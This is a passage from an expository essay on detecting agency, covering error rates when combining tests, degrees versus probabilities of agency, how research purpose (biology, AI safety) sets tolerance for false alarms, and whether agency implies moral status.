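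Nobody knows how common agents are, and the answer depends on what we count as a system. If we include every pebble on a beach, agents will be much rarer than if we include only things that move by themselves. Biehl's approach starts with a broad definition of entities, which helps to avoid missing agents but leaves more room for false positives in later tests. Ten binary variables contain 59,048 patterns, so if we tested them all and wrongly flagged 1% as agents, we would have about 590 false positives.

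One solution is to test the flagged systems again with a second method. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will flag about 98 of the remaining agents and 100 of the other systems, so about half of the systems that both methods flag will be agents. A third such method would raise the proportion to about 99%.

However, different methods may make the same mistakes. Suppose that a tenth of the 9,999 false positives, perhaps unusually complicated thermostats, pass every test we have. About 1,000 will remain however many tests we use, so agents can never make up more than about 9% of the systems that pass.

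The 99% figure also has to come from trials on agents we already recognise. If unfamiliar agents are harder to detect, the method will miss a larger share of them than it missed in the trials.

### What each remedy costs

No method seems likely to avoid both kinds of error, so researchers must choose which errors to accept. Four of the approaches in the literature handle this choice differently.

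| Remedy | What it offers | Errors it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the scope | Reliable verdicts on familiar kinds of system | It misses agents outside its scope, or gives no verdict on them |
| Combine several partial tests | Fewer errors of one kind, or of both if the tests fail independently | False negatives if a system must pass every test, and false positives if it need pass only one |
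| Return degrees | No need to force borderline cases into two groups | Errors return when someone has to choose a cut-off |
| Make verdicts relative to an observer | A clear method once the observer has chosen what to compare | Observers can disagree, and there may be no further fact about who is right |

How we combine tests makes a large difference. Suppose we have three independent tests that each catch 90% of agents and wrongly flag 10% of other systems.

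| A system counts as an agent if it passes | Agents caught | Other systems wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three tests | 72.9% | 0.1% |
| At least two tests | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| At least one test | 99.9% | 27.1% |

Requiring two passes is better than any single test on both counts if the tests are imperfect ways to measure the same thing, but the criteria for agency measure different things. A bacterium meets the criteria taken from living organisms but probably fails the causal criterion. A language-model system that learns from its errors does the opposite. If we require a system to meet both kinds of criteria, we exclude both systems, and if we accept either kind, we include both. We can't use error rates to decide which rule is right, because people disagree about which systems are agents.

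Treating agency as a matter of degree is attractive because there may be no sharp line between a thermostat and a cat. It also reduces a problem that Majumdar raises for AGI. He proves that a system can count as AGI for one mix of tasks but not for another that is almost the same. For example, if AGI requires success on 95% of tasks and a system only just manages it, replacing 1% of the tasks could reverse the yes-or-no verdict, but it would change the success rate by at most one percentage point.

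We can easily confuse a degree of agency with a probability of agency. We might be certain that a thermostat is an agent to a very slight degree. We might also think there was a one in ten chance that a sealed machine was as much an agent as a person. Both could get a score of 0.1, but there is much more reason to investigate the machine. Whoever designed a method that returned a single number would need to specify which of the two it measured.

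A verdict on whether something is an agent can depend on the observer and still be exact. Orseau and colleagues suggest that the starting probabilities could depend on an observer's computing power and prior knowledge. *Language for Description of Worlds* (2020) goes further, arguing that AI should look for agents everywhere, as people do, and that it does not much matter whether an agent is real or fictitious as long as the description of the world is adequate and works well.

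This attitude is sensible for prediction. If a sailor predicts storms accurately by imagining an angry god, the forecasts are just as good even though no god exists. The attitude is less satisfactory when the prediction depends on conditions staying the same. If the sailor also tried to calm the god with gifts, it would matter whether the agent was real.

### How purpose sets the balance

For many biologists, false positives are probably the more serious error. A theory of agency that had to cover candle flames as well as cats could make few claims that were true of both, which would strengthen DiFrisco and Gawne's complaint that the concept isn't useful. Wrongly leaving out a slime mould would matter less, since physiologists could study how it moves and feeds without calling it an agent. Biologists can also limit their scope to organisms without losing much.

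Someone looking for unfamiliar forms of life should accept more false positives because, as Langton worried, known organisms may share some features only by accident. It would make sense to start with a loose test and then examine whatever it finds more carefully.

In AI safety, missing a powerful agent could be much worse than raising a false alarm. This can justify inspecting a flagged system without treating it as dangerous. Suppose that missing an agent is 10,000 times as bad as having to inspect a system. In the example above, a flagged system has about a 1% chance of being an agent, so ignoring it is, in expectation, about 98 times as bad as inspecting it. Inspection is therefore well worthwhile, even though about 99% of the alarms are false.

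Now suppose that shutting a system down costs as much as 1,000 inspections. Doing so after a single alarm would be a mistake. But if a second, independent test raised the probability that the system is an agent to about one half, the expected cost of leaving it alone would be about 5,000 inspections, and shutting it down would be worthwhile. How many false positives we should accept depends on what we will do next, as well as on how bad it would be to miss an agent.

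These sums don't account for how false alarms affect the people who investigate them. People who investigate 99 false alarms for each real one may stop taking alarms seriously, and then overlook agents that the method correctly flags.

Detecting agency may also not be the best way to find dangerous systems, since a virus can do great harm without being an agent and a chess program can pursue a goal without harming anybody. Fox discusses other traits that people may want in intelligent machines, such as being moral, contained (unable to affect what it shouldn't) or corrigible (willing to accept correction). We cannot infer whether a machine has any of these from the fact that it is an agent. If safety researchers can test directly for a harmful ability or tendency, they may not need to settle whether the system is an agent.

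### Agency and moral status

A being has moral status if we have reason to care about what happens to it for its own sake. A baby has moral status even though it isn't morally responsible for what it does. Kagan and colleagues warn that if people infer agency from behaviour alone, they may wrongly hold a system responsible for what it does, or wrongly take it to have interests that deserve moral concern.

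Being an agent does not seem to be enough for moral status. Barandiaran and colleagues count bacteria as agents with norms of their own, yet hardly anyone believes that we wrong bacteria by killing them. Agency does not seem to be necessary either. An animal that could feel pain but not act would fail every behavioural test of agency, but it would presumably still be wrong to hurt it.

Many people think that moral status depends on the ability to have experiences, especially pleasure and pain. Agency is at best indirect evidence of that ability. Kagan and colleagues mention people with a form of blindsight, who have damage to the visual part of the brain and can respond to things they are not aware of seeing. These people are conscious in other ways and their responses are limited, but the example shows that a system can use information to guide its behaviour without being aware of that information.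 A robot that avoids obstacles might therefore not experience anything.

Someone could reply that having goals is enough, because frustrating a being's goals harms it even if it feels nothing. On the loosest definitions, a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room warm, so this view would imply that opening a window harms the thermostat. Anyone who holds it needs a much stricter account of goals, and an explanation of why goals of that kind matter morally when a thermostat's do not.

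Kagan and colleagues think that if two systems process information in the same way, we should describe them in the same terms, even if one is made of living neurons and the other of silicon. They add that sharing a description does not make the systems morally equal, since moral status may depend on which properties a system has and how many. One could object that if two systems were alike in every respect that mattered to experience, their material should make no moral difference, but a test for agency could not show that they were alike in those respects.

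If we wrongly deny that a system has moral status, we may mistreat it on a large scale without noticing. The opposite mistake may lead us to neglect people or animals to protect something that cannot be harmed. Because software is easy to copy, either mistake could apply to millions of copies at once.

Making the verdict relative to an observer cannot avoid the problem either, because a hare's pain is just as bad whether or not an observer needs to treat the hare as an agent. Treating it as one may help a fox to predict where it will run, while a being that could calculate the movements of every particle might not need to.
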